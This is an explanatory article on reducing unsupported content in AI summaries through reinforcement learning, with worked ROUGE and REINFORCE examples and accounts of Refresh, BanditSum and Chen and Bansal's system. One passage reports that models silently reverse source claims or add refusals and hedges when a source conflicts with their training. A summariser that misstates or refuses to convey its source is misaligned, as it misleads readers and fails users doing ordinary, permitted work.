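# Reinforcement learning against unsupported content in summarisation: from sentence ranking to rewards that check the source

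## What is unsupported content in a summary, and how does reinforcement learning work?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn a long text, the source, into a short one that keeps its main points. Most summarisers today are language models, programs that generate text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Their summaries read fluently, but some contain unsupported content, which is anything that is neither stated nor implied in the source, or that contradicts it. Much of the literature calls this hallucination.

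Reinforcement learning is one way to reduce unsupported content. The model writes summaries, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write summaries that score well. How much this reduces unsupported content depends on what the reward measures.

### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true of the world. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* and note that some researchers merge the two terms by treating the source as the facts.

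A statement in a summary can be factual without being faithful to the source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article about Jack Nicklaus, which reports that in 1963 he became the youngest person at the time to put on a green jacket, and that by 1986 he had six. A language model's summary of the article stated that Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times. This is true, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but a reader who knew nothing about golf could not have learned it from the article.

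Faithfulness also differs from factual accuracy when the source is wrong. A faithful summary reports a false claim as the article makes it, so a summary that quietly corrects the error is unfaithful. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested for this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair share a template and differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what the models learned in training in one version and conflicts with it in the other. Another language model judged the summaries, and accepted a faithful summary followed by a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99% of the agreeing versions but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones.

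Some of those failures were refusals or added hedges, which a reader can see. Others were reversals, in which the summary states the opposite of the source without warning. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed 6.2% of the claims on unsafe or socially sensitive subjects before training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 46.9% after it. A reward that compared summaries with facts about the world would encourage a model to correct the source in this way, so a reward meant to produce faithful summaries has to compare them with the source.

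The word "hallucination" makes this point less clear because its meaning has widened. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use it for conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier text or world knowledge. They observe that recent research concentrates on conflicts with world knowledge.

### Contradiction and addition

Ji and colleagues illustrate two kinds of hallucination with a passage saying that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials for a COVID-19 vaccine have started. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 contradicts the source, which they call an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic hallucination, because the passage does not name a country and so neither confirms the statement nor rules it out. Such additions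 can be true, and some give the reader useful background. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are still cautious about them because they cannot be verified from the source, and that they are much less acceptable in summarisation than in open-ended conversation.

Entailment makes these distinctions precise. One text entails another when a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. Let $D$ be the source and $s$ a sentence of the summary, and write $D \vDash s$ for "$D$ entails $s$". The source supports the sentence if $D \vDash s$, and the sentence contradicts the source if the source entails its denial, $D \vDash \neg s$. If neither holds, the sentence is an addition. A source can entail a statement it never makes outright. Ding and colleagues cite an article which reports that the city of Eugene was awarded the 2021 athletics world championships, and that the 2007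 championships in Osaka were "also awarded without a bidding process". The article entails that Eugene's was not the first award made without bidding. Ding and colleagues also use a body of world knowledge $E$ to split additions into two classes. The first contains additions that $D$ and $E$ together entail, such as the Masters victories, and the rest count as fabricated.

### Extractive and abstractive summaries

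An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive summary consists of newly generated text. Generating new text can much more easily introduce content the source doesn't support, though a copied sentence can also mislead when it is read out of context.

Three datasets recur in this field, all pairing sources with human-written reference summaries. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with the short lists of highlights that the two outlets published beside them. XSum pairs BBC articles with their single introductory sentence, which often contains details missing from the rest of the article. TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", pairs Reddit posts with summaries written by the people who posted them.

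Reference summaries in the two news datasets differ in how much they reuse the article's words. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, compared 50 references from each dataset with their articles. About 17% of the words in the CNN/DailyMail references had no match in the article, against 39% in XSum. New words don't prove that content is unsupported, since paraphrases also use them. But a model learns how much to reword from the references it is trained on. Two summarisers trained on CNN/DailyMail drew about 97% of their words from the source even when they summarised XSum articles.

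### How often current models add unsupported content

Published rates of unsupported content in recent models' summaries range from a few per cent to well over half. The highest rates are for small models. The rates also vary partly because some researchers counted sentences, while others counted whole summaries or single claims.

Ding and colleagues had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Each label was then reviewed again, and five language models flagged possible mistakes for another look. Across all the models that wrote the summaries, 15% of sentences were unfaithful, and most of these were fabrications rather than contradictions. The rate was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

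These figures leave out sentences like the one about the Masters. A further 16% of GPT-5's sentences either needed outside knowledge or allowed more than one reading. If everything beyond the source counted as unsupported, GPT-5's figure would therefore be about a fifth. That increase is larger than the difference between GPT-5 and Claude.

An error rate also looks lower when counted per sentence than per summary. The summaries in this set average about five sentences. If 6% of sentences were unfaithful and the errors fell independently, roughly 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) counted whole summaries in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, using GPT-4o to mark any stretch of text inconsistent with the source. Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, produced at least one such stretch in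 17% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and 25% of its XSum summaries. For a one-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64% and 70%.

Automatic tools still find unsupported claims in newer and larger models' summaries of harder material. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on Chinese fiction, research papers, groups of news stories, recorded talks and European Union law. Four automatic tools broke each summary into claims and checked each claim against the source alone. The average score across the tools, roughly the share of claims that the source supports, was between 0.72 and 0.80 for every model on every dataset.

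These scores don't establish that a quarter of what the models write is invented. The human reference summaries scored only 0.69 to 0.85 by the same method, and all four tools used GPT-5.4 to extract and verify claims, so any errors it made could affect every score. The references did worst on the research papers, where the human writers had explained the science to lay readers using accurate background that wasn't in the papers. People who rated the summaries directly judged the references more faithful than the models' summaries, which suggests that the gap between models and people is real even if the absolute level is uncertain.

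The largest count of unsupported content covers Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results and cite web pages. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026 and split the overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these claims. About 4.1% of all claims conflicted with a cited page, and the pages did not address the other 7.0%, at least in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve.

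Smaller studies in specialised fields also found unsupported content. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) reports rates of 12.3% for fabricated content and 47.9% for missing information in a preliminary analysis of 80 summaries of software faults. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness, and the summaries scored worst on unsupported claims.

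Trends are hard to read from such figures because the checkers change along with the models. The company Vectara has published hallucination rates for summaries since 2023, using its own detection model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that the company added a new judge, a language model that works from examples labelled by people, because current detection methods have limitations.

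### Scoring a summary with ROUGE

For most of the field's history, researchers scored summaries more simply, by comparing them with a reference summary. ROUGE is a family of scores that measure how many words or word sequences the two share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

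Take this reference and this generated summary:

- Reference: "US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" (9 words)
- Generated: "Regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021" (8 words)

They share seven words, namely everything in the generated summary except the year. Precision is the shared part of the generated summary, recall is the shared part of the reference, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

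$$
P = \frac{7}{8} = 0.875, \qquad R = \frac{7}{9} \approx 0.778, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{14}{17} \approx 0.82
$$

With the right year, F1 would be 16/17, or about 0.94. The false date lowers the score by 0.12, the same amount as any other single wrong word would. The calculation doesn't use the source.

### Training by imitation

The reference also serves as the model to copy in ordinary training. A summariser reads the source $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model so that the tokens of the reference become more probable. For a reference $y^*$ with $T$ tokens, the quantity to reduce is

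$$
L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)
$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model, $y^*_t$ is the reference token at position $t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is the part of the reference before it. A reference token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gave it probability 0.1. A lower loss means that the model gives the whole reference a higher probability, or likelihood, so this is called maximum likelihood training.

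Imitation has three weaknesses for faithfulness. The loss has no term for importance, so the year of the vaccine's approval gets no special weight. If a reference summary contains details that the source lacks, the model learns to add such details. And the model is never scored on its own summaries, because during training it always continues from human-written words, whereas in use it continues from its own output.

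### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning scores what the model itself writes. In this setting the model is a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of producing the whole summary $y$ from the source $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of the summary's tokens. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that summary, training tries to raise the average reward

$$
J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)
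$$

The sum runs over every possible summary, far too many to list. A policy gradient method gets round this by sampling. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of a quantity is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that the quantity rises fastest, and since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$,

$$
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)
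$$

The right-hand side is an average over summaries drawn from the policy, so even one sampled summary gives an estimate of it. REINFORCE, a rule that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992, makes one update for each sample $\hat{y}$:

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(r(x,\hat{y}) - b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)
$$

The last factor is the change to the model that would make the sampled summary more probable. The bracket is the reward minus a reference level $b$, called the baseline. Its sign determines whether the model gets that change or the opposite one, and its size determines how strongly. The step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number that keeps any one sample from changing the model too much. A summary therefore becomes more probable if the scoring rule gives it a reward above the baseline, and less probable if the reward is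 below it. If the human reference replaces $\hat{y}$ and the bracket is set to 1, the rule becomes a step of imitation again.

Training uses only the reward's value and doesn't require knowing how the reward would respond to a small change in $\theta$, so the reward can come from a ROUGE score, a program that checks the source or a human rating. Because one number covers the whole summary, a single unsupported claim also lowers the probability of the sound sentences around it.

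The baseline is there to reduce noise. Suppose a policy can produce only two summaries, with equal probability: a faithful one with reward 0.9 and one with a wrong date and reward 0.7. A single parameter controls the choice through a logistic function, with higher values favouring the faithful summary, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for the faithful summary and −0.5 for the other. The table shows the resulting change to the parameter, before multiplication by $\alpha$.

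| Sampled summary | No baseline | Baseline of 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faithful, reward 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.05 |
| Wrong date, reward 0.7 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Without a baseline, drawing the worse summary makes it more probable, because its reward is positive. The large steps in opposite directions leave a small gain only over many draws. With the baseline, every draw moves the parameter the right way by the same amount. In real problems, a baseline never removes the variation between steps this completely, but the average step stays correct for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled summary. The probabilities of all summaries add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so the baseline's contribution to the average, $b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is zero.

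$b$ is often the average reward of recent samples, or of other summaries sampled for the same source. Many later systems also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as.

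## How did early sentence-ranking summarisers learn from a reward?

Extractive summarisation gives reinforcement learning a fairly small set of outputs to choose from, because each summary is a selection of sentences from the article. An article of 31 sentences allows 4,495 different three-sentence extracts, while the number of possible abstractive summaries is practically unlimited. Researchers tried reinforcement learning on extraction as early as 2012, but those systems had to learn afresh for every new document, according to *BanditSum* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2018). By 2018 neural networks could learn from hundreds of thousands of articles and then summarise new ones without further training.

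*Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) describes one such system, Refresh, which ranks the sentences of a news article and copies out the top few. Its reward is the ROUGE overlap between this extract and the human-written highlights.

### How Refresh scores sentences

Refresh consists of three neural networks that learn together. One of them, the sentence encoder, turns each sentence into a list of 350 numbers. It represents each word as a list of 200 numbers, called a word vector, then slides filters over windows of one to seven adjacent words. Each filter responds strongly to certain patterns, such as particular names or events. The encoder keeps only each filter's strongest response, and there are 50 filters for each of the seven window widths, which gives 350 numbers.

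The document encoder then reads these sentence vectors one at a time, from the last sentence to the first, and updates its state, a list of 600 numbers that summarises what it has read so far. It reads backwards because the opening sentences of a news story usually matter most, and the state retains more about the sentences read most recently.

Finally, the sentence extractor goes through the article and gives each sentence a probability of belonging in the summary. It takes into account the representation of the whole document and its decisions about the preceding sentences. For sentence $s_i$ of source $D$, the score is

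$$
p_i = p_\theta(y_i = 1 \mid s_i, D)
$$

where $y_i = 1$ means that the sentence goes into the summary. Refresh ranks the sentences by this score and takes the top $m$. Narayan and colleagues set $m$ to three for CNN and four for DailyMail, because the highlights in the two collections averaged 2.6 and 4.2 sentences.

The reward for an extract $\hat{y}$ is the mean of three F1 scores against the reference:

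$$
r(\hat{y}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\text{ROUGE-1} + \text{ROUGE-2} + \text{ROUGE-L}\right)
$$

Narayan and colleagues included ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 to measure how informative the extract is, and ROUGE-L to measure its fluency. The extract's sentences come from the source, but the source is not used to calculate the score.

### The case against sentence labels

Earlier neural extractors learned by imitation. Each training sentence was labelled 1 if it belonged in the summary and 0 if not, and training made the correct labels more probable. But CNN/DailyMail has only highlights that journalists wrote in their own words, with no sentence labels, so researchers had to work out from the highlights which sentences an ideal extractor would have chosen.

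Narayan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a CNN article about Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The article's three highlights are that North Carolina has its first case, that the virus occurs mainly in Africa, East Asia and the Caribbean, and that it is not deadly but can cause weeks of painful symptoms. One way to label the sentences is to compare each one with the highlights separately. This marks 12 of the 31 sentences as positive, which is far too many for a summary. A model trained to imitate such labels tends to produce long, repetitive extracts.

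The alternative is to find the set of sentences that together score highest. Here that set is sentences 0, 11 and 13, with a mean ROUGE of 59.3 out of 100. All other sentences get the label 0, even sentence 1, which reports the state's first case and scores 56.6 when paired with sentence 13. Many extracts of this article are nearly as good as the best one, but the labels mark every sentence outside the best one as equally wrong.

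Both kinds of label also leave a mismatch between training and use. During training, a model that imitates the labels is scored on a separate yes-or-no decision for each sentence, but the finished system ranks sentences, and researchers judge the whole extract by ROUGE.

A model could instead predict each sentence's own ROUGE score and select the highest-scoring sentences, but sentences that score well alone don't always score well together. Sentence 3 scores 35.6 alone, second only to sentence 13, because it contains almost the whole highlight about where the virus occurs. It also reports US health authorities' fear that the virus could take hold in the country, and these extra words lower precision. Adding sentence 3 to sentences 0 and 13 reduces the score from 57.5 to 54.2, slightly below the 54.5 that sentence 13 scores alone.

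The same figures show a limit of the reward. The extract with sentences 0, 3 and 13 touches on all three highlights. The top-scoring extract replaces sentence 3, which says where the virus mainly occurs, with sentence 11, a short statement that other states have also reported cases. None of the highlights contains that statement, yet this extract scores five points more.

### Sampling from a precomputed list

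Refresh starts with random parameters, so under ordinary REINFORCE nearly all its early draws would be poor extracts, and Narayan and colleagues expected it to learn slowly from them. They therefore prepared a short list of good extracts for each article before training:

1. Score every sentence of the article alone against the reference and keep the ten best.
2. Form every combination of up to $m$ of these sentences. There are 175 combinations when $m$ is three and 385 when it is four.
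3. Score each combination by mean ROUGE and keep the best $k$. Five worked best for CNN and 15 for DailyMail.
4. During training, draw one extract from the list and use it in place of a sample from the policy.

In the Chikungunya article, sentence 11 had the tenth-highest individual score, just high enough to pass the first step, and it appeared in the best extract. A sentence with a slightly lower score would have been excluded at the first step, however well it combined with others.

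The training code Narayan released follows the same procedure. The names of its training runs refer to a single sample from multiple "oracle" extracts. "Oracle" is a common term for extracts chosen with access to the reference.

Each draw leads to the update

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r(\hat{y})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid D)
$$

This looks like REINFORCE without a baseline. The derivation of REINFORCE, however, depends on the policy itself supplying the samples, so that summaries the policy favours turn up more often. Here the list stays the same throughout training. If each of its $k$ extracts is equally likely to be drawn, the average update follows the gradient of

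$$
\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(\hat{y}^{(j)}) \log p_\theta(\hat{y}^{(j)} \mid D)
$$

This is the imitation objective with $k$ target extracts instead of one, each weighted by its reward. More generally, when samples come from a fixed distribution and all rewards are positive, the REINFORCE update moves the policy towards a reward-weighted version of that distribution. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, a paper on training language models. Refresh's training is therefore better described as reward-weighted imitation than as trial and error, because the model is never scored on extracts it chose itself.

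### What reward-weighted imitation teaches

The five best extracts of the Chikungunya article show what this training aims at:

| Sentences in the extract | Mean ROUGE |
|---|---:|
| 0, 11, 13 | 59.3 |
| 0, 13 | 57.5 |
| 11, 13 | 57.2 |
| 0, 1, 13 | 57.1 |
| 1, 13 | 56.6 |

Suppose that the model could set each sentence's probability $p_i$ freely and independently. Let $W_1$ be the total reward of the listed extracts that contain the sentence, and $W_0$ the total for those that don't. The part of the objective that concerns this sentence is then proportional to

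$$
W_1 \log p_i + W_0 \log(1 - p_i)
$$

which is highest at $p_i = W_1/(W_1 + W_0)$. The five rewards add up to 287.7. Sentence 0 appears in the extracts worth 59.3, 57.5 and 57.1, so its target is 173.9/287.7, or about 0.60. The next table compares the targets with the two kinds of label.

| Sentence | Subject | ROUGE alone | Individual label | Collective label | Reward-weighted target |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
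| 13 | Painful but not deadly | 54.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Virus reaches North Carolina | 21.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 11 | Cases in other states | 13.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | The state's first case | 18.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Where the virus occurs | 35.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Sentence 3 gets a target of zero despite its high individual score, because none of the five best extracts contains it. Sentence 1, which was excluded under the collective labels, now gets partial credit. The targets produce a graded ranking, which fits Narayan and colleagues' aim of ranking a sentence high if it often occurs in high-scoring summaries.

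ROUGE influences training mostly by determining which extracts get onto the list. Within the list, the size of the reward has little effect, because the rewards differ by less than three points and each extract carries between 19.7% and 20.6% of the total weight. The proportion of the five extracts that contain each sentence is 1.00, 0.60, 0.40, 0.40 and 0, which matches the weighted targets to two decimal places. The weighting does put sentence 11 (0.405) ahead of sentence 1 (0.395), which is enough to make the top three sentences match the best extract.

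It also changes how much each article affects training. An article whose best extracts score around 20 produces updates about a third as large as this one's, other things being equal. Refresh therefore learns more from articles whose highlights reuse the article's wording.

A method can give more weight to the reward differences within a list. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) had already combined imitation with rewards for speech recognition and machine translation in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*. They drew training targets with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the sampling favours higher rewards. With $\tau$ equal to one ROUGE point and the same five extracts, the target would rise from 0.60 to 0.87 for sentence 0 and from 0.40 to 0.77 for sentence 11, and would fall to 0.12 for sentence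 1.

Sampling from the policy would give yet another result, because the average reward is highest when the policy always produces the best extract. If the model could set its probabilities freely for each article, with 59.3 as the best attainable score, training would end with a probability of 1 for sentences 0, 11 and 13 and 0 for the rest. These are the collective labels that Narayan and colleagues had criticised. The partial credit for near-best extracts therefore comes from the precomputed list, not from reinforcement learning itself. In practice, one network has to serve all articles and cannot set its probabilities freely for each, so these figures describe the direction of training more than its result.

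Refresh can also do without a baseline because its list of extracts is fixed. The five rewards average 57.54, and subtracting that average would leave only the best extract with a positive weight. Training would then lower the probability of the other four, although they are among the best of 175 combinations. Sentence 13 appears in all five, so the increases and decreases in its probability would cancel out, and the most useful sentence in the article would receive no signal. For sentence 0 they would never balance, and its probability would keep moving towards 1. Le Roux and colleagues show that, more generally, training on fixed samples with some negative weights can raise its objective without limit by driving the probability of a negatively weighted output towards zero.

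### How well Refresh worked

On the combined CNN and DailyMail test sets, Refresh scored only slightly higher than the lead baseline, which copies the first few sentences of an article. That is a strong strategy for news because journalists put the main points first. Refresh scored 40.0 on ROUGE-1, 18.2 on ROUGE-2 and 36.6 on ROUGE-L, against 39.6, 17.7 and 36.2 for the baseline. Its ROUGE-1 lead over the baseline was larger on CNN (30.4 against 29.1) than on DailyMail (41.0 against 40.7).

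Even this margin depends on how researchers compute the baseline. Narayan and colleagues used the first three sentences of each CNN article and the first four of each DailyMail article. Dong and colleagues used three for both and got a baseline ROUGE-1 score of 40.0, the same as Refresh's. Abigail See and colleagues had reported a baseline score of 40.3 in 2017.

Refresh did much better on ROUGE-1 than an extractor by Jianpeng Cheng and Mirella Lapata, which imitated individual labels and scored 35.5. The two networks are similar but not identical, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Narayan and colleagues also tried starting with imitation and gradually shifting to training on the model's own samples. The resulting model performed worse than an existing extractor trained only on collective labels.

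Refresh's lead over the other systems was larger in human rankings than in ROUGE scores. Narayan and colleagues randomly selected 20 articles, ten from each collection, and asked five participants to rank four summaries of each for informativeness and fluency. The four were the journalists' own highlights and the outputs of Refresh, the lead baseline and See and colleagues' abstractive system. Participants ranked Refresh first 35% of the time and the human highlights first 39% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. They ranked the abstractive system first 14% of the time and the lead baseline first 11%.

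For a second test on the same articles, the researchers wrote 71 factual questions, two to six per article. Five people answered them from each system's summaries without seeing the article or the highlights. A correct answer earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

| Summary | Score on the questions |
|---|---:|
| Refresh | 66.3% |
| Lead baseline | 36.3% |
| See and colleagues' abstractive system | 28.7% |

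Refresh's gain of thirty percentage points over the baseline is striking, given that ROUGE barely separates the two. But the researchers wrote the questions from the reference summaries, without looking at the articles, so the test measures how much of the highlights' content a summary covers, not whether the source supports the summary. An invented sentence wouldn't lower a summary's score unless it displaced or contradicted an answer, and participants couldn't have noticed it because they never saw the article. The test also favours a system trained to reproduce what highlights contain over one that always copies the article's opening.

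One test article, about a plane that made an emergency landing after a passenger lost consciousness, shows the difference. One question asked who had backtracked on saying that the crew reported a pressurisation problem, and the answer was the Federal Aviation Administration. Refresh's extract included a sentence in which the agency "initially reported a pressurization problem and said it would investigate", but not the retraction. A reader could guess the right answer from this extract without learning that the agency had retracted the statement.

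Copying sentences from the source keeps a system from inventing statements, though later researchers found misleading extracts in the output of systems like these. Researchers also later used question answering as a reward for extraction, as well as a test.

### BanditSum: learning from the policy's own extracts

BanditSum uses the same mean-ROUGE reward as Refresh but applies it to extracts that the current policy chooses. Its name comes from the contextual bandit, a decision problem in which a learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. Here the situation is an article and the action is a complete three-sentence extract.

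The network gives every sentence an affinity between 0 and 1. To build an extract, BanditSum draws a sentence with probability proportional to its affinity, then draws again from the remaining sentences until it has three. It occasionally picks a sentence uniformly at random to keep exploring during training. For each update, Dong and colleagues drew 20 extracts from one article.

BanditSum's baseline is the reward of the extract the current network would produce if it always took the sentence with the highest affinity. A sampled extract then becomes more probable only if its reward exceeds this baseline. Dong and colleagues found that leaving out the baseline lowered ROUGE scores by about two points.

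BanditSum used no extractive labels or precomputed lists, and reached a ROUGE-1 of 41.5, compared with 40.0 for Refresh. Sampling from the policy can therefore work for sentence selection without first training the model by imitation. BanditSum took about 76 hours to train, compared with about 12 for Refresh, excluding the time needed to prepare Refresh's lists.

Dong and colleagues also had four volunteers compare the two systems' summaries of the 20 articles from the Refresh study. The volunteers preferred BanditSum for avoiding repetition (an average rank of 1.30 against 1.55, where lower is better) and Refresh for coverage (1.34 against 1.58). Overall, BanditSum ranked only slightly better, at 1.50 against 1.53. Dong and colleagues credit the more exact policy gradient with improving overall quality, but such a small difference on 20 articles can't establish an improvement, and the two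 systems also have different networks, which could explain any difference.

### Selecting sentences and rewriting them

Copied sentences are often longer than a summary needs, as sentence 3 of the Chikungunya article was. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, therefore use two networks. An extractor picks sentences from the source one after another, and a rewriter, which they call the abstractor, compresses and paraphrases each one. The rewriter's only input is the sentence it is rewriting, and it can copy words from that sentence or generate them from its vocabulary.

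Before any reinforcement learning, both networks learned by imitation. For every sentence in a reference summary, Chen and Bansal found the source sentence that shared the most wording with it, measured by ROUGE-L recall. The extractor learned to pick these source sentences, and the rewriter learned to turn each one into the matching reference sentence. This preparation was necessary because a random extractor would give the rewriter irrelevant sentences to learn from, and an untrained rewriter would make the rewards for good and bad selections hard to tell apart.

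Reinforcement learning then trained the extractor on the result of its choices after rewriting. Let $d_{j_t}$ be the source sentence picked at step $t$, $g$ the rewriter and $s_t$ the sentence in position $t$ of the reference summary. The reward for the step is

$$
r_t = \text{ROUGE-L}_{F_1}\bigl(g(d_{j_t}),\, s_t\bigr)
$$

A long source sentence is no longer a disadvantage if the rewriter can cut it to the right part. This is also why the imitation stage measured recall, which is higher when a source sentence contains more of the needed content, while the reward is an F1 score, which also depends on how concise the rewritten sentence is.

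#### The critic

The extractor makes several choices per summary, and some positions promise more reward than others. Chen and Bansal trained an additional network, the critic, to predict the total reward still to come from the current position. This total, $R_t$, counts rewards further in the future slightly less, by a factor of 0.95 per step. The extractor's update multiplies the gradient for its choice by

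$$
A_t = R_t - b(c_t)
$$

where $c_t$ is the position before the choice and $b(c_t)$ the critic's prediction. The critic thus supplies a learned baseline, which doesn't depend on the sentence that the extractor then picks. The critic itself learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the totals that follow.

#### Learning when to stop

Refresh and BanditSum extract a fixed number of sentences, but Chen and Bansal's extractor chooses when to stop. At every step, it treats stopping as one more candidate alongside the remaining sentences. The reward for stopping is the ROUGE-1 score of the whole rewritten summary against the whole reference. Once the system has produced as many sentences as the reference contains, any further sentence it picks gets a reward of zero.

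These rules discourage summaries that are too short or too long. An extractor that stops too early misses the rewards for the reference sentences it hasn't reached, while a surplus sentence earns nothing and delays the final reward. With a discount of 0.95, a final reward of 0.50 is worth only 0.475 one step later, so a surplus sentence increases the total reward only if it raises the final ROUGE-1 by more than that loss. Early in training, the average reward was low because the extractor kept adding sentences that earned no reward. The average rose quickly once the extractor had learned to stop.

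#### The frozen rewriter

Chen and Bansal kept the rewriter fixed during reinforcement learning to protect its fluency, because earlier systems that applied ROUGE rewards word by word could raise the score while making the language less readable. They also tried training the rewriter by reinforcement, but this did not improve overall ROUGE. They attribute this to rewarding each sentence separately, which can encourage repetition across sentences.

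Freezing the rewriter also means that the reward can't correct the rewriter's mistakes. One of Chen and Bansal's sample outputs summarises an article about a rowing team whose boat sank on the Thames. According to the article, rescuers returned the rowers to Putney and the boat went back to Oxford's base, but the system wrote that "the rowers were returned to oxford 's base".

The reference sentence about the boat is "the sunken eight was recovered and returned to oxford 's base". If the possessive ending counts as a word, the system's sentence has eight words and the reference sentence has eleven. They share six in the same order, so the ROUGE-L F1 is 12/19, or 0.63. The accurate sentence "the rowers were returned safely to putney" shares only three words with the same reference sentence and would score 0.33. The wrong sentence scores nearly twice as high, and the extractor is rewarded for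 choosing the source sentence it came from. The extractor can learn to avoid sentences that the rewriter handles badly, but only when the mistake lowers the overlap with the reference.

The false statement uses only words from the article, which is typical of the system. Only 0.3% of the words in its summaries were absent from the source, compared with 10.8% in the references, but 31.6% of its four-word sequences were new. The rewriter mostly deletes words and joins what remains, so its errors are more likely to attach a true detail to the wrong subject than to introduce a new name or number.

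### What reinforcement learning added

Chen and Bansal tested their system with and without reinforcement learning, which shows its effect more clearly than the comparison between Refresh and earlier extractors. The table shows their results on CNN/DailyMail alongside those for Refresh and BanditSum.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |
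| Refresh | 40.0 | 18.2 | 36.6 |
| BanditSum | 41.5 | 18.7 | 37.6 |
| Chen and Bansal, extractor only, imitation | 40.17 | 18.11 | 36.41 |
| Chen and Bansal, extractor only, with reinforcement | 41.47 | 18.72 | 37.76 |
| Chen and Bansal, with rewriter, imitation | 38.38 | 16.12 | 36.04 |
| Chen and Bansal, with rewriter, with reinforcement | 40.04 | 17.61 | 37.59 |
| Chen and Bansal, with rewriter, reinforcement and reranking | 40.88 | 17.80 | 38.54 |

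Reinforcement learning added 1.3 points of ROUGE-1 to the extractor alone and 1.7 points to the full system. The last row includes a further step that picks the combination of alternative rewrites with the fewest repeated word pairs. Even with this step, rewriting scored lower than copying whole sentences on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but higher on ROUGE-L.

Human judges were less decisive. Chen and Bansal asked three people to compare their full system's summary with one by See and colleagues' system for each of 100 articles. On relevance, 137 judgments favoured Chen and Bansal's system, 120 favoured the other, and 43 were ties. If the judgments are treated as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. The relevance rating combined including important content, avoiding repetition and avoiding contradictory or unrelated information, so it can't show whether the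 summaries had become more faithful.

Rewarding each sentence separately has another weakness. It ties the reward to the order of the reference summary, so a well-chosen sentence receives little reward if the extractor picks it one step too early. *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) uses the ROUGE-L of the whole summary instead. Because a single score at the end would give little guidance about individual choices, the reward at each step is the change in ROUGE-L from adding that sentence.

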